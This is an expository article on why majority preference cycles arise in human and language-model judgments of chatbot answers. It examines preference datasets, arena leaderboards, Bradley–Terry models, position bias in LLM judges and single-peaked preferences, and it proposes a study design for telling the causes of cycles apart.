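Suppose that 20% of evaluators rank three answers A over B over C, perhaps because A is correct and C is badly wrong, and the other 80% rank them at random. The random rankings split evenly on each pair, so A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the vote. A panel of three still forms a cycle 5.0% of the time, but the chance is below 3% for a panel of 101 and practically zero for 1,001. A minority that shares a judgment can therefore make cycles rare in large panels, as long as no equally large group favors the opposite order.

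Voters don't agree on which party is best, so shared judgments of quality can't fully explain why cycles are rare in elections. Barbaro and Kurella point to the way voters disagree. Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from their own political position, so they rarely ranked the middle party of three last. This makes some of the rankings required for a cycle scarce.

The 2017 Dutch election shows the effect in an unusually close race. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and D66 narrowly beat GroenLinks. Reversing both of the first two results would create a cycle. Their margins are only 15 and 8, but the two reversals are unlikely to occur together because a respondent who favours the VVD over D66 usually also favours the VVD over GroenLinks, which helps one reversal and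 hinders the other. Only the ranking GroenLinks over VVD over D66 helps both, and just 50 respondents held it. Close margins therefore produce fewer cycles than they would if the results for each pair were independent.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to chatbot answers. Where one answer is correct or plainly more useful, people should agree more than voters do, and cycles should be rarer. Where several competent answers differ mainly in tone or length, they may be much more evenly matched than political parties are, and people may have no shared scale on which to place them. The 0.06% figure is a reason not to take impartial culture literally, but it can't be used as an estimate of how often cycles occur among chatbot answers.

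### What a dataset needs

A direct estimate of the cycle rate requires several people judging at least three answers to the same prompt, and comparisons of every pair in the loop. Most preference datasets fail one of these requirements because their makers collected them to train reward models, for which even a single judgment on one pair is useful.

Scores can stand in for direct comparisons if they come from several people. Each person's scores amount to a ranking, which can't contain a cycle, but combining several people's rankings can produce one. For example, three people's scores can give Condorcet's three rankings even if every answer has the same average score. This is why Barbaro and Kurella could look for cycles in ratings. A dataset that publishes only average scores can't be used to find these cycles.

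First choices alone aren't always enough to tell whether majorities form a cycle. If three evaluators each pick a different favourite from A, B and C, the majorities from their full rankings might form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example, or they might fit a single order. Counting each pick as a win over every answer passed over doesn't help, because A then beats B whenever more people picked A than picked B. These majorities always follow the number of picks, so they can never form a cycle.

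| Dataset | What evaluators do | Can it show a majority cycle among answers? |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Score two answers to a prompt | No, there is only one pair |
| PRISM | Write a prompt, then score several chatbots' answers to it | No, each prompt has one evaluator |
| UltraFeedback | A language model scores several answers on four criteria | No, each criterion gives one consistent order |
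| MultiPref | Several people compare two answers at a time | Only for a prompt whose pairs close a loop |
| Community Alignment | At least ten people pick a favourite on each of 2,582 prompts | No, favourites don't determine the other majorities |
| CoVal | About 17 people rank four answers to a prompt | Yes |

PRISM is large, with 8,011 conversations from 1,500 participants, but it can't show majority cycles among answers to the same prompt. Up to four chatbots answer each opening prompt, but participants chose their own topics, so only one person ranked each set of answers. Pooling the ratings could show a cycle among the chatbots themselves, since an average of 924 people rated each one.

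### One dataset with the right design

The exception in the table is a dataset that Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released at OpenAI in *CoVal* (2026). They recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, then rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained.

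If cycles among answers are common for any prompts, they should be common for these. The prompts were chosen because values affect how people judge the answers, and a language model wrote the answers to reflect different views of the ideal reply. A cycle rate from these prompts would therefore probably overestimate the rate for everyday requests.

The rankings in the release serve mainly to check whether scores based on the participants' criteria predict which answers people prefer. For one of these checks, in a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues averaged each answer's position across people's rankings. Average positions always give an order, possibly with ties, even when the majorities form a cycle, so agreement with that order is not evidence against cycles. To look for cycles, a researcher would have to use the individual rankings to count the majority on each of the six pairs.

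The panels are too small to confirm a cycle on any single prompt. With 17 evaluators, an answer needs 13 votes before its lead over another is distinguishable from a tie. A cycle of three answers requires three such leads, or 39 votes in total, but an evaluator with a consistent ranking can vote for at most two of the three, so 17 people can supply only 34. For the same reason, the weakest majority in a cycle of three cannot exceed two thirds when everyone has a consistent ranking, and confirming a cycle even at that maximum takes about 35 people per prompt.

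Counting cycles across all the prompts would be more informative. Each prompt has four answers, which form four triples, so the 986 prompts contain 3,944 triples. If 17 people ranked the answers to every prompt at random, about 8% of the triples, or roughly 300, would be cyclic. A count far below that would show that people share some order even on contested questions. Some cycles would still occur by chance, so a researcher would need to simulate panels, as in the bootstrap described earlier, to find out whether there were more cycles than chance would explain.

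The follow-up study had larger panels but less varied answers. It covered 140 prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. If the new participants had each ranked the maximum of 20 prompts, they alone would have provided about 42 evaluators per prompt. The three answers to each prompt were the original favourite and two rewrites of it. People probably disagree less sharply about versions of one text than about answers written from opposing viewpoints, so cycles with large majorities are unlikely.

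Even a well-counted majority may be unstable if some evaluators answer carelessly. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent evaluators from a dataset of harm ratings, and the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts.

### Cycles made by switching criteria

The table lists UltraFeedback as unable to show a majority cycle, but in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test their preference model on four "cyclic" datasets drawn from it. They needed examples that no single score can represent, so they built them by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next.

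UltraFeedback contains ratings of each answer for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took prompts with at least three rated answers and searched for triples whose ratings formed a cycle across criteria. In their example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. The honesty ratings put C above A and A above B, so B only has to beat C on helpfulness to complete the cycle. Such a cycle means that two criteria disagree about one pair, which is unsurprising, and it can occur without cyclic majorities in any group of people.

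The four datasets contain between 216 and 363 examples each. These sizes reflect how many suitable triples the search produced, so they don't measure how often evaluators' preferences cycle. Dividing them by the number of triples searched wouldn't give the rate of majority cycles either, because the result would measure disagreement between criteria.

The selection also explains why a reward model based on Bradley–Terry did poorly on them, with accuracies between 50% and 63%. In a complete cycle of three, any set of scores gets at least one comparison wrong, so accuracy can't exceed 67%. This fairly tests whether a model can represent cycles, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a developer loses on ordinary data.

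Zhang and colleagues also offer two examples meant to show that cycles can arise without a change of criteria. They suggest why some evaluators might prefer A to B, others B to C, and others C to A, but they present no votes. The UltraFeedback ratings they print don't support the cycles. In the first example, about the history of an arts centre in Mississippi, the cycle requires B to beat C, but C has the higher rating on three of the four criteria. In the second, about a school cooking competition, the cycle requires A to beat B, but B has the higher rating on three of the four.

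## What produces cycles: disagreement, mixed prompts, several criteria and uneven attention

Pooled votes can show that majorities form a cycle without showing its cause. A cycle can arise because people disagree, but also when they all agree, when each person weighs several criteria, or when people overlook differences between answers. Telling these causes apart requires information that most vote collections leave out, such as who cast each vote and whether that person would vote the same way again.

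### People who disagree

In Condorcet's example, three people each have a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only in the group's majorities. Two camps, each with its own ranking, can also produce a cycle, but only if people within a camp don't always vote the same way. Otherwise the larger camp decides every pair. Suppose 60% of evaluators lean towards the order A, C, B and 40% towards B, C, A, and the votes within each camp fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

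| | Larger camp (60%) | Smaller camp (40%) | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | under 1% | 53% |
| B over C | 27% | 95% | 54% |
| C over A | 27% | over 99% | 56% |

The smaller camp's preference wins on two of the three pairs because its members are nearly unanimous. Two Bradley–Terry camps of equal size can't produce a cycle, because the majority on each pair then prefers the answer with the higher total score across the two camps.

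Chawla and colleagues found opposing orderings in human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, which assumes that each vote comes from one of several hidden orderings and estimates each ordering and its share. An ordering that favored children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the human comparisons. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them, and a third ordering accounted for the remaining 15%. Chawla and colleagues don't report whether the pooled human majorities form a cycle. Their mixture assigns orderings to votes, not people, so the orderings could belong to different people or to the same people on different occasions.

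To attribute a cycle to disagreement, a researcher needs each person's votes on all three pairs for the same prompt, which arena data rarely include. If nearly everyone's own votes fit a ranking and the majorities still form a cycle, disagreement is the cause.

### Prompts that call for different skills

A cycle can also appear among chatbots when all the evaluators agree completely. Suppose a third of the prompts ask for code, a third for writing and a third for mathematics, and the evaluators all agree on which chatbot is best at each.

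| Kind of prompt | Everyone's ranking |
|---|---|
| Coding | A over B over C |
| Writing | B over C over A |
| Mathematics | C over A over B |

A beats B on coding and mathematics, B beats C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and mathematics. Each winner gets 67% of the pooled votes. If coding grows to 51% of the prompts and the other two kinds split the rest equally, A beats B and B beats C with 75.5% each, and A beats C with 51%. The cycle disappears, although neither the chatbots nor the evaluators' opinions of them have changed.

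Two kinds of prompt are enough to produce a cycle if pairs of chatbots are compared on different mixes of them. Suppose everyone ranks A over B over C on coding and the reverse on writing. If coding makes up 60% of the prompts used to compare A with B and B with C, but only 40% of those used to compare A with C, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes. This could happen on Arena if A and C were compared mainly in a period when users asked for more writing. Weighting the votes so that every pair has the same mix of prompts would remove this kind of cycle.

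One way to check whether mixed prompts explain a cycle is to rank the chatbots separately for each kind of prompt, combine the rankings in proportion to each kind's share of the votes, and see whether the pooled cycle reappears. This is better than just looking for cycles within each kind, because each kind has only a fraction of the votes, so a real cycle within coding, for example, could easily go undetected.

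Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, split 89,193 decisive Arena votes in this way, though they didn't look for cycles. The votes covered 52 chatbots and prompts in 116 languages. The researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each of 388 groups of at least 50 votes, defined by language, language family, task or a combination of these. They then compared how far apart the highest and lowest scores were. A wide spread means that, in most pairings, the fitted scores give one chatbot a high probability of winning.

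Splitting by language widened the spread about a hundredfold. Splitting by task alone or by hour did not, so those groups looked much like random ones. The task result is some evidence that the example above doesn't describe Arena. If coding and writing had strongly opposed rankings, separating them should have made the scores sharper. The evidence is limited because the ten task categories overlap, so a single prompt can count as code, problem solving and technical accuracy.

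The language result is less certain than its size suggests. With 52 chatbots, a Bradley–Terry model has 51 free scores, and it can fit 50 votes almost perfectly whatever they are. A chatbot that won all of its few comparisons has no finite best-fitting score. Moondra and colleagues measured the fit on the same votes they used to estimate the scores, so overfitting would look like agreement. Their example from Italian creative writing shows how sparse the votes can be. Voters preferred one version of Llama 4 to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Amazon chatbot. The fitted model still ranked all four in one order, although nobody had compared a chatbot from one pair with a chatbot from the other.

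Two of their other figures also need care. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same pair offsets them. Votes that follow a single score per chatbot would produce the same figure if the winner of a typical pair took 64% of the votes, because the 36% on the losing side would cancel 36% on the winning side. They also find that five rankings together "cover" over 96% of the votes, meaning that at least one of the five gives the actual winner a reasonably high probability. This is not evidence of five real groups of voters, because a single ranking and its exact reverse would cover every vote. A stronger test would be to predict votes that were not used in the fit, and to compare language groups with random groups of the same size.

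Even if the differences between languages are real, they wouldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of mixed prompts. Different people write the Thai and English prompts and judge the answers. The prompts also test different skills, since a chatbot may write worse Thai. Bilingual evaluators who judged the same requests in both languages could help separate the two effects.

### Several criteria in one person's judgment

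One person with settled tastes can also make cyclic choices. In 1954 Kenneth May suggested treating a person's criteria as voters. Someone who picks whichever option is better on most criteria can cycle just as a committee can, and the earlier example with three scoring categories would work the same way for a single person.

Amos Tversky described another way cycles can arise in 1969, in which people ignore small differences on the criterion they care about most. For example, an evaluator might choose the answer with fewer errors if the difference is at least two, and otherwise choose the shorter answer.

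| Answer | Errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 300 |
| B | 2 | 200 |
| C | 3 | 100 |

B beats A because it is shorter and has only one more error. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because C has two more errors than A. The rule is easy to state and not obviously foolish, and someone who follows it will produce the same cycle every time.

Using several criteria can therefore produce stronger cycles than disagreement between evaluators can. If everyone used the rule above, the vote would be unanimous at all three steps. When every evaluator has a consistent ranking, the weakest majority in a cycle can't exceed two thirds. The same limit applies to mixed prompts if each pair is compared on the same mix and everyone is consistent on each prompt. A cycle whose weakest majority is well above two thirds would point to something within each person's judgment. None of the cycles in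 human votes described earlier is known to be that strong.

An analysis of a public benchmark offers an analogy for criteria acting as voters. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used results from HELM, a test suite that measures chatbots on accuracy and also on efficiency. They let each metric "vote" for the chatbot that did better on it. On the questions about formal logic, three metrics gave these orders:

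| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so comparing the models by how many of the three criteria they win produces a cycle. This method ignores the size of each difference, so a sixth of a byte in length counts as much as 25 points of accuracy.

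Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects, but they searched many triples of metrics to find them. The 23 chatbots also form 1,771 triples, and three random rankings would make about 98 of those cyclic, so it isn't surprising that most subjects contain at least one cycle. No person voted in any of these comparisons. An evaluator who adds up scores on each criterion with fixed weights would never produce a cycle, but the benchmark can't show whether real evaluators do this or count how many criteria favor each chatbot.

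Repeating the comparisons would help to identify this cause. The same person should produce the same cycle later, and the cycle should disappear when the researcher asks them to judge by a single criterion, such as accuracy.

### Differences that evaluators overlook

Some differences between answers are large but hard to see. A fluent answer may contain a mistake that only a careful reader would catch. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models this by giving every pair its own level of attention:

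log-odds of A over B = d + β × (value of A − value of B)

The value of an answer is how good the evaluator would judge it to be after examining it fully. The attention level β, which can't be negative, measures how strongly the difference in value between two answers affects the vote. The term d is a default tendency, such as choosing the answer on the left or the one in a familiar format. Under this model, an even split can mean that two answers are equally good or that evaluators missed the difference between them.

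Uneven attention alone can't produce a majority cycle. If d is zero, the majority never favours the worse answer, because β can shrink a difference but can't reverse it. Uneven attention can still make the Bradley–Terry model fail, as in the earlier example, where the fit ranked B above A even though every majority was correct.

A majority cycle also requires a default tendency. Suppose A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0, and evaluators like C's format enough to add 0.4 to its log-odds against A or B.

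| Comparison | Attention | Noticed difference in value | Effect of format | Log-odds | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | A, 60% |
| B over C | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | B, 60% |
| A over C | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | C, 60% |

Evaluators see that B is better than C, but nothing in the comparison between A and C prompts them to notice the difference in value, so they choose by format. If they paid equal attention on all three pairs, value and format would add up to one score per answer and there would be no cycle.

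Votes alone can't confirm this account. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that for any values and any attention levels, some set of default tendencies reproduces the win rates exactly, so the cycle in the table would fit just as well if C were the best answer and A the worst. Even without default tendencies, votes don't determine how large the differences in value are. If A beats B with 60%, the difference could be 1 with attention of 0.4, or 10 with attention of 0.04, and more votes would only measure the 60% more precisely. For the same reason, the small misfit that the paper finds in Arena votes is consistent with uneven attention but isn't evidence for it over mixed prompts or disagreement, as the paper acknowledges.

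Response times could add information that votes lack. The paper reanalyses an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference in how close the two bars were to the target. The effect of a given difference on the log-odds varied by a factor of six between participants. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits.

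People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference. People may have looked longer at a bar because they were already leaning towards it, so this doesn't establish that looking caused the choice.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to chatbot answers. Both bars were in plain view, but an evaluator can miss a subtle error in an answer and may then take as long as one who sees two equally good answers. An experiment would be more convincing than response times. A researcher could randomly assign evaluators to two groups, show both groups the same pairs, and give one group a note pointing out factual errors. If inattention causes the cycle, it should weaken or disappear in that group.

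### People who answer differently the next time

People don't always give the same judgment twice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which participants scored chatbots' answers, for cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of the 683 cases they found (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the exchanges were identical. One participant gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These 44 cases can't show how often identical exchanges get different scores, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their different scores. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real opinion, and that in 14 the person had formed a view on the spot from whatever seemed relevant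 at the time.

These are ratings of single answers, so they don't measure cycles, but we can calculate how similar instability would affect pairwise choices. If a person's considered ranking is A, B, C, and they pick the higher-ranked answer in each pair 80% of the time, one round of the three comparisons forms a cycle 16% of the time. Two rounds both form a cycle in the same direction less than 2% of the time. Repeating the comparisons therefore distinguishes this instability from a rule like Tversky's, which produces the same cycle in every round.

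Random slips in individual judgments cancel out in a large crowd, so the majority favours the better answer in each of the three pairs among answers A, B and C. Unstable judgments can produce a lasting majority cycle only if the instability depends on which pair is being compared. If comparing A with B makes most people think about style, and comparing C with A makes them think about accuracy, many votes will shift in the same direction. This is the several-criteria mechanism, with the pair determining which criterion people use.

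### Language models as judges

When a single language model judges every comparison, disagreement between evaluators can't explain a cycle. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on the instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, ran each order twice and averaged the results. For four chosen sets of three chatbots, they counted the instructions on which the judge's choices were intransitive.

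| Gaps between the three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. GPT-4-Turbo did much better and was weakest when the chatbots were closely matched. Both judges date from 2023, and current ones may well do better.

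Much of the intransitivity came from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. A judge that always picked the answer shown first would produce a cycle if the researcher showed A before B, B before C, and C before A. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, swapping the order reversed at least one of the three choices on over 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders reduced intransitive choices by 17% to 44% compared with choosing the order at random.

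GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles even on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its choices, so position bias wasn't the only cause. When Xu and colleagues asked the judge to reason step by step before its verdict, position bias fell but intransitive choices became more common. They suggest that the judge applies different hidden criteria to different pairs when the answers are similar in quality. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by holding the criterion fixed. A checklist of what to look for reduced intransitive choices only slightly.

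These are cycles among answers to one instruction. When Xu and colleagues averaged the judge's preferences over all instructions, none of the 1,140 triples among 20 chatbots formed a cycle. Pooling prompts can create cycles, as in the coding example, but here it removed them. The averaged preferences were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the chatbots tested, tied with GPT-4o but beat Claude 3 Opus with 72%, while GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with 68%.

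Other published rates for language-model judges look far higher, partly because they measure something different. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% non-transitivity for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to a group linked by a cycle, with a pair counted as tied if swapping the order of the two answers changed the result. Suppose seven answers follow a perfect ranking except that the last beats the first. All seven then count as non-transitive, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. A tie between the first and the last would also make all seven count as non-transitive, without creating any majority cycle.

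### A third of judge profiles contain a cycle

Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, counted cycles in a much larger set of judge results, which they used to test a ranking algorithm. They used ten language-model judges, sorted 63 chatbots by strength into nine groups of seven, and divided 200 questions into 40 blocks of five. Each combination of one judge, one group and one block is a "profile", which makes 3,600 profiles. In 1,249 of them (34.69%), at least three chatbots formed a majority cycle over the five questions.

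Here the judges scored each answer separately, so on any one question a judge's scores rank the seven answers consistently, possibly with ties. The cycles can only come from pooling the five questions. In this they resemble the coding, writing and mathematics example, with questions in place of kinds of prompt.

With only five questions, however, a chatbot that beats its rival on 60% of questions in the long run will still lose the majority about 32% of the time. The grouping also puts chatbots of similar strength together, which makes chance cycles more likely. If coin tosses without ties decided all 21 pairs in a profile, 99.76% of profiles would contain a cycle, far more than the actual 34.69%. Random rankings are a fairer comparison, because each question ranks the chatbots in a consistent order. Five random rankings of seven chatbots would produce an average of about 2.4 cyclic triples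 per profile.

The 34.69% figure can't show which of two explanations for the cycles is right, but comparing the 40 blocks could help. If three chatbots excel at different kinds of question, the same cycle should recur in many blocks and also appear when all 200 questions are pooled. If the cycles come from having only five questions per block, the chatbots involved and the direction of the cycle should change from block to block.

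### Several orderings inside one language model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a single language model can behave like a crowd. They asked seven openly available models to compare 50 jokes, 50 people in Moral Machine dilemmas, 50 American cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life, repeating every pair with four wordings and in both orders. In nearly all combinations of model and task, their test based on strong stochastic transitivity rejected the idea that one score per item could explain the choices. Keeping the wording and order fixed didn't remove the excess violations of transitivity.

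For example, three of GPT-OSS 20B's choices form a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The mixture model that Chawla and colleagues fitted has up to five hidden orderings. Ordering k has weight πₖ and a chance αₖ of choosing at random:

P(i beats j) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−gapₖ))]

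where gapₖ is the score of i minus the score of j in ordering k. They then calculated an effective number of orderings, which is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out.

| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

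The mixture often predicted choices on unseen pairs better than a single Bradley–Terry model did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

The mixture doesn't explain the inconsistency in 8 of the 28 combinations, where one ordering had practically all the weight even though the earlier test had rejected a single score in nearly every combination. That inconsistency must have another cause, such as errors that affect several comparisons together. Values close to five are also uncertain, because in simulations the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

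A model can also have several orderings without having several sets of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet it took at least two orderings to describe the answers of four of the seven language models. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. About 14% of the triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 6% for the average city. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Multiple orderings for the moral dilemmas may also reflect confusion rather than different values, but those answers can't be checked against population data.

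The language-model judges' cycles came from the position of answers, shifting criteria, pooling different questions or confusion about facts. Each of these can occur with a single judge and no human voters, so none of these results measures disagreement among people. Even where a hidden ordering resembles a human one, its weight is not a share of the population. Gemma 4 31B used only one ordering for the moral dilemmas, and it resembled the ordering behind 59% of the human comparisons. Treating that model as a stand-in for the public would miss the other 41%.

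### A study that would separate the causes

To tell the causes apart, a researcher would need the same people to judge the same answers to the same prompts, with every pair compared and every comparison repeated.

| Possible cause | What to compare | What to expect if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between people | Each person's votes on a prompt with the majorities on that prompt | People are consistent but the majorities cycle |
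| Mixed prompts | Majorities on single prompts with pooled majorities | Only the pooled majorities cycle |
| Several criteria | One person's repeated votes, with and without a single stated criterion | The same cycle returns, but not under a single criterion |
| Uneven attention | Random groups with and without help in spotting errors | The cycle weakens with help |
| Position bias | The same pair in both orders | The cycle depends on the order |
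| Unstable answers | The same pair in the same order on different days | A person's cycles rarely return |

Suppose three chatbots each answer 30 prompts, with ten prompts each for coding, writing and mathematics. Sixty people compare all three pairs for every prompt, twice in each order, which makes 360 comparisons per person and 21,600 in total. The repeats should be days apart, because people who remember their earlier choice may make it again. A further round could give a random half of the participants notes on factual errors, and another could ask for judgments of accuracy alone.

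Sixty people would be a small panel for any single prompt. An answer needs 39 of the 60 votes (65%) before its lead is distinguishable from a tie, which is close to the two-thirds limit. Most of the evidence about disagreement would therefore have to come from pooling all 30 prompts. The repeats would show how consistent each person is, but they wouldn't make up for having too few people.

CoVal, OpenAI's dataset of ranked answers, has part of this design. It could show cycles that come from disagreement between people, but each person gave a single ranking per prompt, so it can't show whether one person's pairwise choices would form a cycle.

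## What a cycle does and does not say about a single axis of preference

Pooled chatbot votes don't meet the conditions under which a majority cycle among three answers would show that people judge answers along more than one dimension. Even under perfect conditions, the absence of cycles would not show that people judge answers along a single shared dimension.

### Two meanings of "one axis"

One kind of axis is a quality score that everyone wants higher, such as the number of correct steps in a proof. People who could see the scores would all rank the answers the same way, so any disagreement would come from mistakes. Readers usually interpret leaderboard scores in roughly this way.

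The other kind is a line on which people have different favourite points. With answer length, for example, one person may want 50 words and another 500, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of one person's liking along the line has one peak. The definition depends only on the order of answers along the line. A person prefers answer B to answer A if B lies between A and their favourite, but they may rank answers on opposite sides of their favourite either way.

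With a short answer S, a medium answer M and a long answer L, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked: S>M>L, M>S>L, M>L>S and L>M>S. The other two put the medium answer last. Single-peakedness becomes much more restrictive as answers are added. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, calculate that 67% of the possible rankings of three options are single-peaked along a given line, compared with 33% for four, 13% for five and 1% for seven.

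### Why people on one line can't produce a cycle

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give a short proof. Suppose every evaluator has a consistent ranking without ties, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any two groups that each contain more than half of the evaluators must have a member in common, so:

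- someone prefers A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks C last
- someone prefers B to C and C to A, and therefore ranks A last
- someone prefers C to A and A to B, and therefore ranks B last

In the cycle, each of the three answers is somebody's last choice. If the answers lie on a line, one is between the other two, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks it last. Someone whose favourite is at or to the left of the middle answer prefers the middle answer to the one on the right, and someone whose favourite is further right prefers it to the one on the left. The cycle therefore cannot occur if everyone has single-peaked preferences on the same line.

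Black's argument also shows that if an odd number of people are ordered by their favourite points, the median person's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Against any answer to its left, it gets the votes of the median person and everyone to their right, who together are more than half. The same reasoning applies to any answer to its right.

Even when everyone's rankings fit a single line, majority preferences with ties can violate weak stochastic transitivity without forming a majority cycle. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, two people rank B>A>C and two rank C>B>A, and both rankings fit the line A, B, C. A ties with C and C ties with B, yet all four people prefer B to A.

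### From a cycle to "no common axis"

People whose preferences all fit a single axis provably can't produce a majority cycle, given certain other premises. A cycle therefore shows that no single axis fits everyone only if those premises hold, and pooled arena votes violate some of them.

| Premise | What can happen without it | Pooled arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| The same population judges every pair | The majorities need not have a member in common | Different users judge different pairs, often at different times |
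| The options stay the same | An option can move along the line between comparisons | A chatbot writes a new answer to every prompt |
| Everyone answers the same question on every pair | Each pair can bring a different criterion to mind | Users decide for themselves what makes a reply better |
| People vote as they rank | Slips can be more common on one side | Arena doesn't measure how consistent a user is |
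| The majorities are real | Chance can complete the circle | Most pairs have too few votes to confirm a narrow lead |

The first premise doesn't require the same people, since large random samples of one population would satisfy it. Arena's samples aren't random in this way, because chatbots are added and removed over time and the users who compared A with B may differ from those who later compared C with A. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* includes a similar caution about its own analysis, because Arena chose which pairs to compare.

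The second premise fails on any leaderboard of chatbots. Suppose everyone cares only about length and likes 200 words best. Three chatbots answer three equally common kinds of prompt as follows.

| | Words from A | Words from B | Words from C | Everyone's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 200 | 250 | 300 | A>B>C |
| Second kind | 300 | 200 | 250 | B>C>A |
| Third kind | 250 | 300 | 200 | C>A>B |

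The pooled votes form the same cycle as in the coding, writing and mathematics example, but here there is only one axis and people agree on which point is best.

The premise that people's votes match their rankings is easier to overlook. In the earlier example, one camp ranks A>C>B and the other B>C>A, and both rankings fit a line with C in the middle. The pooled votes still form a cycle because members of the larger camp vote against their own ranking more often than members of the smaller camp do, and collecting more votes wouldn't remove it.

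### How many people a cycle takes off the line

Even if all the premises hold, a cycle only shows that the line doesn't fit everyone. Feld and Grofman point out that one person who doesn't fit can be enough to produce a cycle. Suppose 50 people rank A>B>C, 50 rank B>C>A and one ranks C>A>B. A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50. The majorities form a cycle, yet the line A, B, C fits 100 of the 101 people.

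The size of the majorities sets a minimum number of exceptions to a single axis. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, at least 20% hold both preferences and so rank C last. In a cycle of three 60% majorities, the same reasoning shows that at least 20% rank each answer last, including whichever one we place in the middle of the line. With three 51% majorities, the minimum is only 2%.

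Gharat and colleagues found a cycle among image generators with majorities of 52%, 52% and 51%. Even if the cycle was real and everyone had judged the same images, a single axis could still fit 97% of the voters, so claiming that people have no common axis would badly overstate the evidence.

### No cycle, but no line either

We can infer even less about a single axis of preference from the absence of a cycle. Suppose five people rank A>B>C, one ranks B>C>A and one ranks C>A>B. A beats B by 6 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 1 and A beats C by 5 to 2, so the majorities fit the ranking A>B>C. But no single axis fits all seven people, because the answer in the middle of an axis can't be anyone's last choice, and each of these three answers is someone's last choice.

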